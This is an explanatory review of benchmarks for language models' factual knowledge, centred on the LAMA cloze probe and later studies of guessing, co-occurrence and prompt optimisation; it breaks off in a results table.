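# Benchmarks for the factual knowledge of language models

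## What it means to measure what a language model knows

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of writing, and it picks up facts in the process. If a user asks for the capital of Uganda, a current model will normally answer "Kampala" without looking anything up, because training has stored that fact somewhere in its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the network. Researchers call whatever a model can answer from its parameters alone its *parametric knowledge*. Since 2019 they have built many benchmarks to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

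Answering factual questions with a search tool is a different ability from answering them from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave fifteen models a closed-book test, with no access to any source, and a separate test with search. GPT-5 mini scored far below Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book test (16.0% against 63.2%) but above it with search (67.9% against 63.9%). The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the benefit of searching. Benchmarks of parametric knowledge, such as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), therefore run without tools.

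### Tokens, probabilities and log-likelihood

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Each model has its own fixed vocabulary of them, about 30,000 for BERT, the Google model used in much of the early work. Models also split words differently. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) points out that one version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens while another keeps it whole, and that RoBERTa, a close relative, splits 88% of the names of UN member countries. This matters for testing because a model predicts one token at a time, so a three-token answer takes three predictions.

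Each prediction is a probability distribution. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. After "The capital of Uganda is", a good model puts much of the probability on "Kampala" (or on its first piece). Some also goes to "a", some to "Entebbe", and a little to every other token.

*Causal models*, such as those in OpenAI's GPT family, predict each token from the tokens before it. *Masked models*, such as BERT, predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. A masked model can therefore use the word "Uganda" to fill the gap in "___ is the capital of Uganda". A causal model reaches the gap before the word "Uganda", so a fill-in test for causal models has to put the missing word last.

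Multiplying the token probabilities of a causal model gives the probability of a whole sentence. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log p(w₁, …, wₙ) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The sum is the *log-likelihood* of the sentence. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the sentence is more probable. In an example from Wiland and colleagues, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" has a log-likelihood of −6.2. Replacing Kampala with Bandar Seri Begawan lowers it to −7.1, with Thimphu to −8.4, and with Buenos Aires to −9.8. If these are natural logarithms, the difference of 0.9 makes the true sentence about two and a half times as probable as the next most probable one.

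Each additional token multiplies a name's probability by a factor of at most one, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Some researchers correct for this by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens. Masked models don't process text from left to right, so they need a different method. Researchers usually hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden tokens. This sum, called a *pseudo-log-likelihood*, can be used to rank sentences, but it is not the logarithm of a sentence's actual probability.

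### Facts as triples

Test designers need facts with agreed answers, and many have taken them from knowledge bases. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describe a knowledge base as a set of *triples* that each join a subject to an object by a relation, such as (Uganda, capital, Kampala). The best-known knowledge base is Wikidata, a volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia. It dates from 2012 and holds more than 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. To turn a triple into a test item, a designer writes a *template* for the relation, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]", and fills in the slots.

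Relations differ in how many subjects and objects they connect. "Has capital" is roughly *one-to-one*, because a country generally has one capital and a city is generally the capital of one country. "Has official language" is typically *many-to-one*, since many countries can share a language, and a model can score well by naming a common language regardless of the country. "Shares a border with" is *many-to-many*, so a test that expects a single answer can mark correct answers wrong. If the answer key lists only Poland as Germany's neighbour, a model that names Denmark loses the point.

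Anyone can look up whether Wikidata contains a particular statement, but a language model has no entries to look up. It only makes predictions, and it makes them whether or not there is a fact to predict. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with GPT-3. The model continued "Alan Turing was born in" with "London", which is correct, at 83% confidence. It also continued "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at 21%, although Turing never married and Wikidata records an explicit "no value" for his spouse. Since a model gives some probability to every continuation, anyone measuring its knowledge has to decide how much probability, in what kind of test, counts as knowing.

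### One fact in five formats

Designers have settled on a handful of formats. Here is the Ugandan fact in each.

| Format | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze statement | "The capital of Uganda is ___." | "Kampala" gets the highest probability in the vocabulary |
| Ranked statements | Four complete sentences, one for each candidate city | The Kampala sentence gets the highest log-likelihood |
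| Multiple choice | "What is the capital of Uganda?", with four lettered cities | The model gives the letter for Kampala |
| Short answer | "What is the capital of Uganda?" | The model writes "Kampala", or something a grader accepts as the same |
| Open request | "Tell me everything you know about Uganda." | The model brings up the fact by itself, and a checker confirms it |

Cloze tests usually report *precision at k*, or P@k. For one fact, P@k is 1 if the correct answer is among the k highest-ranked candidates and 0 otherwise. For a whole benchmark, it is the average over all facts. If the correct answer is "Kampala" and the model ranks it third, the model scores 0 on P@1 and 1 on P@10. When a test has only a few candidates, as with ranked statements, designers tend to report P@1 alone, which is then the same as accuracy.

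A model can pass in one row of the table and fail in another. Kampala has the highest of the four log-likelihoods above, but the other cities are the capitals of Brunei, Bhutan and Argentina, so a loose association between Kampala and East Africa would be enough to rank it first. The same model might fail if the options included Entebbe, the seat of government in colonial times. A cloze test is stricter because it compares Kampala with every other word in the vocabulary, including Entebbe. It is sometimes too strict, because a model that continues "The capital of Uganda is" with "a" gets no credit, although a correct sentence can begin that way.

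A model can score much higher on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions in short-answer form. For *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about events that happened after the release of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They first asked three sizes of the model each question eleven times without answer options, and discarded any question that any of them ever got right. When given options for the remaining questions, the largest model picked the correct one about 44% of the time. It could not have learned these facts in training, so the remaining explanations for its score are guessing, clues in the options and inference from older facts.

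Open requests have a different weakness, because a model may leave out facts it knows. A model that describes Uganda at length without naming the capital may have put other things first. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) argues for open requests, though, because a list of fixed questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. Open requests also produce facts in varying forms. GPTKB is a knowledge base built from what a model states about one subject after another. Its *Kampala* entry, with 56 statements, does say that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, but with Kampala as subject and Uganda as object. Its Uganda entry lists five names under "head coach". A checker has to decide how to treat the reversed statement and the five names.

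### Rival definitions of "knows"

Safavi and Koutra reviewed the early work and observed that studies reached different conclusions because they used different standards for what a model should know. Researchers still have no common standard.

The simplest criterion is whether the model ranks the right answer first. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, adopted it for LAMA, an early and influential cloze test. Under this criterion, a model knows a triple if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the triple. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likewise treats a correct completion as a sign that the model has mastered the fact. One completion is weak evidence, however, because chat models usually sample their tokens and may answer differently the next time. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge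 Propagation* (2026) therefore takes ten answers and counts the fact as known if no wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is "Kampala", a model would pass with four answers of "Kampala", three of "Entebbe" and three of "Jinja".

Another standard compares true answers with false ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, form every pair of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer to a question and define the degree of knowledge as

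K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The model in the example above has K = 1 when the wrong answers are the three foreign capitals. If Entebbe were added and scored higher than Kampala, K would fall to 3/4. K also depends on the source of the scores, which can be the model's output probabilities or the outputs of a small classifier that reads the network's internal states. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for 9% of their questions, such a classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

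Neither standard, as researchers usually apply it, tests whether a model still answers correctly when the wording changes. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model can complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly more than half the time on every phrasing tested, including reversed questions such as "Kampala is the capital of which country?"

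Under the most lenient standard, a model knows a fact if at least one context leads it to produce the answer. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) defines known facts this way, provided the context does not contain the answer. Calderon and colleagues use a similar condition for a separate notion they call encoding. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it when given the original passage up to the answer.

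Suppose a model answers "Kampala" to the direct question seven times out of eight, but answers "Kenya" to the reversed question five times out of eight. It knows the capital of Uganda by the majority and some-context standards, but not by the every-phrasing standard. The number of prompts also affects the result, since adding phrasings can only remove facts from the every-phrasing count and adding contexts can only add facts to the some-context count. A statement that a model knows 60% or 90% of a set of facts therefore means little unless it also gives the standard and the number of prompts used.

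Some philosophers set a stricter standard for knowledge. On one account, which Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models, a model knows a statement only if it also accepts what follows from it and accepts nothing that contradicts it. When they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. By this account, it does not know that platypuses are mammals. Few people would pass such a test on every subject, and no large benchmark applies it in full. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% denied that current models know anything. Of the computer scientists, 34% said that models do know things and 31% said that they don't. Benchmark designers mostly set this dispute aside and use "knows" as shorthand for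 passing their own test.

### Other routes to a correct answer

A model can give the right answer without having stored the fact, most obviously by guessing. Choosing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and most guesses are better than random. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or it may answer "Sweden" because the name looks Swedish, and the output is the same in both cases. Among the philosophical accounts in Fierro and colleagues, those that address lucky guesses do not count them as knowledge, either because a guess is not a belief or because it is a belief without justification.

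Inferred answers are harder to classify. A model that has stored the location of Uganda's parliament but not the name of the capital could infer the capital from that location. This is as good as recall for a user who wants the answer, but it inflates a researcher's count of stored facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch off *thinking*, the intermediate text that many models generate before they answer, when they test whether a fact is encoded. They allow it in some of their tests of whether the model knows the fact. Switching off thinking only reduces the problem, because a model can still make short inferences without writing them down.

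The remaining possibility is that the model has seen the test. Researchers call this *contamination* when a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data. A model can memorise "B" as the answer to a multiple-choice question about Uganda without learning anything about the country. Contamination is harder to define for cloze statements, because "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" is both the test item and the kind of sentence from which a model learns the fact. Petroni and colleagues noticed that the models least sensitive to the wording of a query were also most likely to have seen the query sentences in training. Safavi and Koutra considered it an open question in 2021 how much overlap between test and training data is acceptable, and designers have since taken practical measures without settling it. Cheng and colleagues publish half of their 2,104 closed-book questions and keep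 the other half private. Ye and colleagues write one set of questions from passages of the training text and another about events after the model's release, so that they know which material the model has seen. Outsiders can write the first kind only for the few models whose developers release the training text.

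## The LAMA probe: filling in the missing word

In 2019 most researchers took pretrained models such as BERT and trained them further for particular tasks. Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London wanted to know how many facts these models already held before any further training, so they built LAMA, short for "language model analysis".

### Building the test

LAMA has about 51,000 items from four sources. Google-RE is a collection of roughly 60,000 facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues kept three of its five relations (place of birth, date of birth and place of death), for 5,527 facts. The largest share of items, 34,039 facts from 41 relations, came from T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples that a program matched to Wikipedia sentences. Each of these relations has at most 1,000 facts. ConceptNet, a knowledge base of common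 sense, supplied 11,458 facts from 16 relations, for example that ravens can fly. The researchers wrote the last 305 items by hand from questions in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___."

For Google-RE and T-REx, the researchers wrote one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". ConceptNet already had sentences expressing its facts, so they blanked out the object in those. Most later work used only the T-REx part, according to *KAMEL*, a newer dataset of the same kind, and people who quote a single LAMA score usually mean the score on T-REx.

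Every answer had to be a single token. Testing longer answers requires choosing how to search through token sequences and how to correct for their length, and Petroni and colleagues thought these choices would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. This rule excludes answers such as Buenos Aires, and later probes were designed partly to avoid this restriction.

The models also had vocabularies of very different sizes. ELMo's had about 800,000 tokens, many times more than BERT's, and ranking the correct token first is harder with more candidates. All the models therefore ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that their vocabularies had in common.

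Relations with several correct objects needed another adjustment. When scoring the fact that Germany borders Poland, the scoring program first removes Germany's other listed neighbours from the ranking, so a model isn't penalised for ranking Denmark above Poland. This works only for answers listed in the data. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", BERT-large put "India" slightly above the expected answer, "Uganda". Kenya has relations with both countries, so the model's point depended on whether the data also listed India.

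Petroni and colleagues computed P@1 for each relation and then averaged over relations, so a relation with a few hundred facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

### Scoring one query

One of the published examples is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Conti was a Baroque composer from Florence. These were the five most probable tokens for BERT-large:

| Rank | Token | Log probability | Probability |
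|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | about 17% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | about 17% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | about 15% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | about 9% |
| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | about 8% |

Rome's probability is higher than Florence's by a margin too small to show after rounding, so the fact scores 0 on P@1 and 1 on P@5. The model has narrowed the answer down to Italian cities, perhaps only because the name is Italian, but ranks none clearly above the rest. Neither score reflects this very well, since a wild miss would also score 0 on P@1 and certain recall would also score 1 on P@5.

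BERT-large usually produced a word of the right type even when the word was wrong. Some answers counted as errors on P@1 only because their form or spelling differed from the answer key. It completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs", where the key had "dog". For the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, it ranked "Labour" first and the expected spelling, "Labor", fifth.

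### The results

Petroni and colleagues tested six models: two sizes of BERT, two versions of ELMo, Transformer-XL and a convolutional network called fairseq-fconv. They left out GPT-2 because its large version was not yet public.

They compared the models with two baselines. The simpler one always gives the most common answer for each relation, such as the same city for every birthplace. It counts the answers in the test data itself, so no model that always gives the same answer for a relation could do better.

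The other baseline was a relation extraction system, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples. The researchers gave it the Wikipedia sentences that expressed the test facts, so it did not have to recall them. It did have to work out which entity each name referred to, a step called entity linking. With simple string matching for this step, it scored only 6.1% on T-REx. The score rose to 33.8% when the researchers added an "oracle", which linked the names correctly whenever the program had found the right relation in a sentence, even if it had picked the wrong subject or object.

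| P@1, in % | Commonest answer | Relation extraction with oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| – one-to-one (2 relations, 937 facts) | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| – many-to-one (23 relations, 20,006 facts) | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| – many-to-many (16 relations, 13,096 facts) | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
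| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

On T-REx, BERT-large came within 1.5 points of a system that was given the relevant sentences and generous help in reading them. On Google-RE it did better than that system, although it got only 1.4% of birth dates right. The four other language models scored between 4.7% and 18.3% on T-REx, below the baseline of giving the most common answer.

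Knowledge explains only part of BERT's lead over those models. As a masked model, BERT can use words after the blank, such as "position" in "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", which the causal Transformer-XL cannot. BERT had also trained on about 3.3 billion words, against 103 million for Transformer-XL. The amount of training text does not explain the whole difference, because one version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words, including Wikipedia, and scored 7.1%.

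BERT-large's score varied considerably by relation type. It scored 74.5% on the one-to-one relations, "capital" and its inverse, "capital of", where guessing is almost useless. On many-to-many relations it scored 24.3%, only 2.3 points more than the baseline of giving the most common answer. BERT and the baseline may well be right about different facts, so BERT was not necessarily guessing, but the score gives little evidence that it was doing anything better. The clearest evidence of knowledge therefore comes from fewer than 3% of the T-REx facts. Relations with several correct objects have remained difficult for much larger models and are the subject of *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026).

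On the SQuAD items, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it finds. DrQA scored 37.5% on P@1, against 17.4% for BERT-large. On P@10 the gap narrowed to 63.5% against 57.1%, or about 20 of the 305 questions. They called this gap remarkably small, given that BERT had no search engine and no training in answering questions. On T-REx, too, BERT ranked the right answer among its top ten in around 60% of cases. A top-ten place is weaker evidence of knowledge than a first place, since a model can get there by listing plausible words of the right type. But it does suggest that another program could use information that the model's first choice does not reveal.

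### Is the score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues found that some alternative templates worked better than their own and others worse. They concluded that a LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model knows. They argued by analogy with a knowledge base, which has a single identifier for each relation. Someone who types "is-working-for" when the identifier is "works-For" gets no answers, even though the knowledge base contains the facts.

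The hand-written templates missed a good deal of what BERT could recall. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) generated alternatives by extracting wordings from Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a fact, and by translating existing templates into German and back. They then used a separate set of Wikidata facts to find out which wordings worked. With the best single template for each relation, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.3% to 39.4%, and with a weighted combination of templates it reached 43.9%. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. Replacing "is a subclass of" with "is a type of" raised the score by 22.7 points, and replacing "plays in" with "plays at" raised it by 23.2 points for the positions of athletes.

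Jiang and colleagues also found that BERT-large got 56.1% of the facts right with at least one template. This measure is close to the some-context standard of knowing, but it is not a safe lower bound on what the model knows, because a model that varies its guesses over about forty attempts per fact will sometimes be right by luck.

The lower-bound argument assumes that a correct completion always comes from a stored fact. That holds for a knowledge base but not for a language model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how much this can matter when researchers optimise their templates. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of a template with vectors of numbers and adjusts these on example facts until the model answers as accurately as possible. It raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 48.6%. They also applied the method to a network of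 the same design with random parameters, which stores no facts. It still got some facts right, mostly because the adjusted vectors made the network produce the most common answer for the relation. Templates made of real words can have the same effect. An earlier automatic method had produced "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" as a template for the office a person held, and with it BERT answered "bishop" for every subject.

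To separate the two effects, Zhong and colleagues set aside 10,546 facts that simple models or networks without BERT's pretrained knowledge could predict from the example facts. OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on these facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the other 23,493. The gain on the second group is the better estimate of what the hand-written templates had missed, although some of those facts may also be predictable in ways the researchers did not try. On the two capital relations, where common answers don't help, OptiPrompt did worse than the original templates (59.6% against 68.0%).

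Hand-written templates are not trained on example facts, so the original LAMA scores do not have this problem. BERT can still guess correctly, however, from the look of a name or because a relation has one dominant answer. Such guesses raise the 32.3% score, while clumsy templates lower it, so the score is not necessarily a lower bound on BERT's factual knowledge.

### Facts or co-occurrence?

Petroni and colleagues also questioned whether their result showed that BERT had learned how subjects and objects are related. BERT had trained on Wikipedia and had probably seen the sentences behind the Google-RE facts, but it might have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to appear together.

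The two possibilities are hard to tell apart because a sentence that states a fact also puts its subject and object together. They lead to different answers when the subject appears more often with a wrong object than with the right one. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives an invented example in which "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" 19 times. A model that relied on these counts would name Toronto as the capital.

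Kang and Choi tested models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, whose training text is public. They also built a baseline without a language model. For each T-REx subject, it picked the possible answer to the relation that shared the most training documents with the subject. This baseline got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, the largest open model they tested, when GPT-J chose from the same answers. GPT-J's errors sometimes followed the same counts. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, with 5,167 shared documents, instead of Nokia, with 1,744. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J preferred a word with a higher count than the right answer, so the counts don't explain the other 62%.

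Equal scores do not prove that a model works by counting. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how much co-occurrence in the training text affects the predictions of BERT and its relatives. They compared the object that appears most often with a subject to the runner-up, using both normal templates and templates that express a different relation. For BERT-large, appearing most often with the subject made an object 19.8 percentage points more likely to be predicted. Having the exact test sentence in the training text had an effect of only 4.1 points. In one of their examples, the model filled in "France" after both "Paris, the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of". BERT may therefore rely on co-occurrence even for the capital relations, where it did best. The estimates assume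 that no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the predictions, which the researchers could not test.

In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) had BERT-type models restore a missing word in Wikipedia sentences, then hid some of the remaining words and measured how far the right answer's reciprocal rank fell. Reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. For BERT-large, hiding the words nearest to the gap lowered it by 0.41, hiding the words that most often co-occur with the answer lowered it by 0.18, and hiding the words that determine the fact lowered it by 0.16. In a separate cloze test, the models did better on the facts for which they had relied more on the determining words.

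Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that language models can answer simple questions using facts learned as co-occurrences, but that those facts carry over poorly to reasoning. LAMA's cloze statements are about as simple as questions can be, so a model can complete them with this weaker kind of knowledge.

### Language models as knowledge bases

The title of the 2019 LAMA paper asks whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. The idea was attractive because engineers who built a knowledge base from text had to chain together programs that find names, link them to entities and classify the relations between them. These programs often needed annotated examples, and each passed its errors on to the next. The engineers also had to decide in advance which relations to include. BERT nearly matched such a system without any of this. When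 Petroni and colleagues gave their relation extractor more text, its results hardly changed, whereas language models and their training data were likely to keep growing. The researchers concluded that models "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases" extracted from text.

That conclusion is narrow. It compares BERT with one automatic extraction system, and both got about two thirds of the T-REx facts wrong. A lookup in Wikidata would have returned the right answer every time, because the T-REx facts come from there.

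A year later, several of the same researchers had become more doubtful. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) thought it unlikely that a model with a fixed number of parameters could reliably store the millions of facts in Wikipedia. When they added a paragraph found by a search system to each cloze statement, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.3% to 43.1% without further training. With a passage already known to be relevant, it reached 62.6%. The scores with added text measure reading as much as memory, and they suggested that a model might be more useful when combined with a store of text than as a replacement for one.

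Razniewski and colleagues objected to using language models as knowledge bases, citing problems that better scores would not fix. The editors of a knowledge base can trace a statement to its source and correct it. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", although he died in Wilmslow. The error may come from Warrington Crescent, a London street with a memorial plaque to Turing, but nobody can check this in the model, and there is no entry to correct. Long lists are also a problem. Wikidata had all 73 Turing Award winners at the time, while GPT-3's ranking mixed winners with other computer scientists and gave no indication of where to stop.

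Razniewski and colleagues did see an advantage in the breadth of models' knowledge. GPT-3 correctly named three of Turing's colleagues, and the major knowledge bases lack a "worked with" relation. They proposed keeping the knowledge base and using the model as a second check on new entries. Other researchers still try to fill knowledge bases directly from models, and they hold regular competitions. The LM-KBC challenge ran for the fourth time in 2025, and *REAP* (2026), a method for building knowledge bases from a model's closed-book answers, cites a 2026 contest in predicting complete entries.

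## Whether fill-in-the-blank scores show knowledge or guessing

A model cannot answer "I don't know" on a cloze test. BERT ranks some word first for every LAMA item, and if it has not stored the fact, its top word is the one that best fits other cues. A person's name may suggest a nationality, or a template may usually end in a particular word, and some of the resulting answers will be right. From 2019 onwards, several groups tried to find out how much of the score comes from such answers, mostly by removing or altering one cue at a time.

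### Names that suggest the answer

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, compare BERT to a quiz contestant whose correct answer seems less impressive after a wrong one. BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

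To measure the effect, the researchers made LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a version of LAMA without the questions that are easiest to guess from a name. They used two filters:

- The string filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
- The person-name filter uses BERT's own associations. For Jean Marais, the researchers asked BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and then did the same for "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, they deleted the question. They did this for languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, and it removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

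On Google-RE and T-REx together, BERT-base scored 29.2% before filtering, 22.3% after the string filter and 20.2% after both filters. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

Poerner and colleagues checked whether the remaining questions were simply harder by testing a variant of BERT that never sees the subject's name. In place of the name, it receives an *entity vector*, a list of numbers that another program learned for the subject's Wikipedia article from the encyclopedia's text and links. This variant scored 29.1% on the original questions and 28.2% after both filters, so the remaining questions are not much harder for a model that cannot use names. But the 28.2% is weak evidence of BERT's own knowledge, because the vectors add information from outside BERT.

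BERT's 20.2% is also an imperfect measure of its knowledge. The filter deletes the question about Marais's native language because a right answer would not show whether BERT had recalled the fact or guessed it, but BERT may well have stored that fact. The nine-point fall therefore shows how much of the score came from questions with helpful names, but not how many of those answers were guesses.

Larger causal models also use names. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on shortcuts such as names. They also filled templates with the names of invented people, about whom no model can have stored anything. Meta's Llama 2 still made thousands of confident predictions, meaning that the same answer was among its top three for at least five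 phrasings. A model can therefore guess and still give the same answer when the prompt is reworded, for example by inferring from the form of the name Kye Ji-Su that the person is a citizen of South Korea.

Elazar and colleagues, in their study of co-occurrence, point out that a good model should make an educated guess about a fact missing from its training text. Rome, for example, is a sensible guess for the birthplace of someone named Enrico Fermi. But they note that this does not justify guessing on LAMA, because its facts come from Wikipedia, which the tested models were trained on.

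### Answers that are common anyway

A model can still gain points on LAMA-UHN by guessing the most common answer for each relation. On the T-REx part, according to Zhong and colleagues, a program that always did this scored 23.8%, while BERT-base scored 21.8% with the original templates. Many relations in LAMA have one dominant answer. In the test data, the answer is French for more than half of the people in the native-language relation and Antarctica for 72% of the places in the continent relation.

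In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test set without dominant answers. WIKI-UNI has the same 41 relations as T-REx and about as many facts, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. If BERT were mostly recalling facts, its answers should be spread much more evenly on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but they were not.

| Average over relations, in % | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
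|---|---|---|
| Questions whose correct answer is the commonest one | 22.0 | 1.7 |
| Questions to which BERT-large gave its own commonest answer | 31.1 | 27.1 |
| BERT-large's P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |

BERT-large kept giving the same few answers, and its score fell by almost half. For more than half of the relations, its answer frequencies on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8.

Cao and colleagues traced these habits to the templates. They hid the subject as well as the object, so BERT had to complete "___ was born in ___" without a name. BERT's probabilities for the second blank form a *prompt-only distribution*, which shows the answers the template favours by itself. For more than half of the relations, this distribution correlated above 0.6 with the answers BERT gave when the subjects were included. The researchers concluded that BERT was mainly guessing among answers the template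 made likely, with a moderate influence from the subject.

This conclusion is probably too sweeping. The correlations cover all of BERT's answers, and most of those were wrong. They may largely describe what BERT does when it has not stored a fact, so it could still be recalling facts in the other cases. A score of 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is also about ten times what a model could get by always giving the same answer, although names that hint at the answer account for some of that.

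Jiang and colleagues corrected for dominant answers while keeping LAMA's own facts. They calculated accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaged over the answers, so that French counts no more than Danish. Under this scoring, a program that always gives the most common answer falls from 22.0% to 2.2%, but BERT-large falls only from 32.3% to 25.7%. Since a constant answer scores near zero on both this measure and WIKI-UNI, the gap between 25.7% and 16.5% needs another explanation, most likely that the two datasets contain different facts. A set with equal numbers of facts for every answer needs more facts about rarely mentioned places and things, which BERT may not have learned. Wiland and colleagues later addressed uneven answers when they designed BEAR.

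### Searching for better prompts

If the template influences the answer this much, it may also hide some of a model's knowledge. Researchers tried to solve this problem by replacing LAMA's hand-written templates with ones that a program had found. They called any such query text a *prompt*.

Jiang and colleagues extracted wordings from Wikipedia sentences in two ways. The simpler method keeps the words between the subject and the object. The other analyses the grammar of the sentence, so it also finds wordings such as "capital of France is Paris", where the words that express the relation come before the subject.

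The largest improvement was for religion, where "[X] who converted to [Y]" scored 60 points higher than LAMA's "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) attributes the original's low score to its grammar. TheLAMA sentence calls for an adjective such as "Christian", but the answer key lists nouns such as "Christianity" and "Islam". BERT may therefore have been marked wrong for answering with an adjective even when it had the right religion.

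*AutoPrompt* (2020), by Taylor Shin and colleagues, places a fixed number of tokens between the subject and the gap and changes them one at a time. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to pick a replacement that should make the correct answers to a set of example facts more probable. The resulting prompts don't have to be readable sentences, and they are mostly gibberish. OptiPrompt replaces the tokens with vectors.

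Both methods raised the scores considerably, but both had access to example facts, which contain regularities that help predict the answers. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the subjects' names, without a language model, and it got 24.6% of the T-REx facts right. For instance, it learned that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. A prompt can also pick up such regularities, and the score then reflects them as well as the model's knowledge.

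The control, a network with random parameters, gives a first idea of how much the prompts learn. On a slightly smaller version of the test, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the real BERT-base and 19.9% with the random network. AutoPrompt scored 44.6% and 0.0%, respectively.

AutoPrompt's zero on the random network is misleading. That network is hard to optimise, so AutoPrompt may have failed there but still exploited the examples on the real model. Zhong and colleagues found that it had. With the real BERT, six of its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for a person's employer, "[X] 1987adeNBC computing succeeded ___", almost always led to "IBM". Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and correct answers from the prompts, but that was evidently not enough.

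Subtracting the random network's score from the real model's would therefore not isolate what the model knows. Zhong and colleagues' split between predictable and other facts is more informative. They applied it to Jiang and colleagues' paraphrased templates, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt.

| BERT-base, P@1 in % | Original templates | Paraphrased templates | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
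| All T-REx facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
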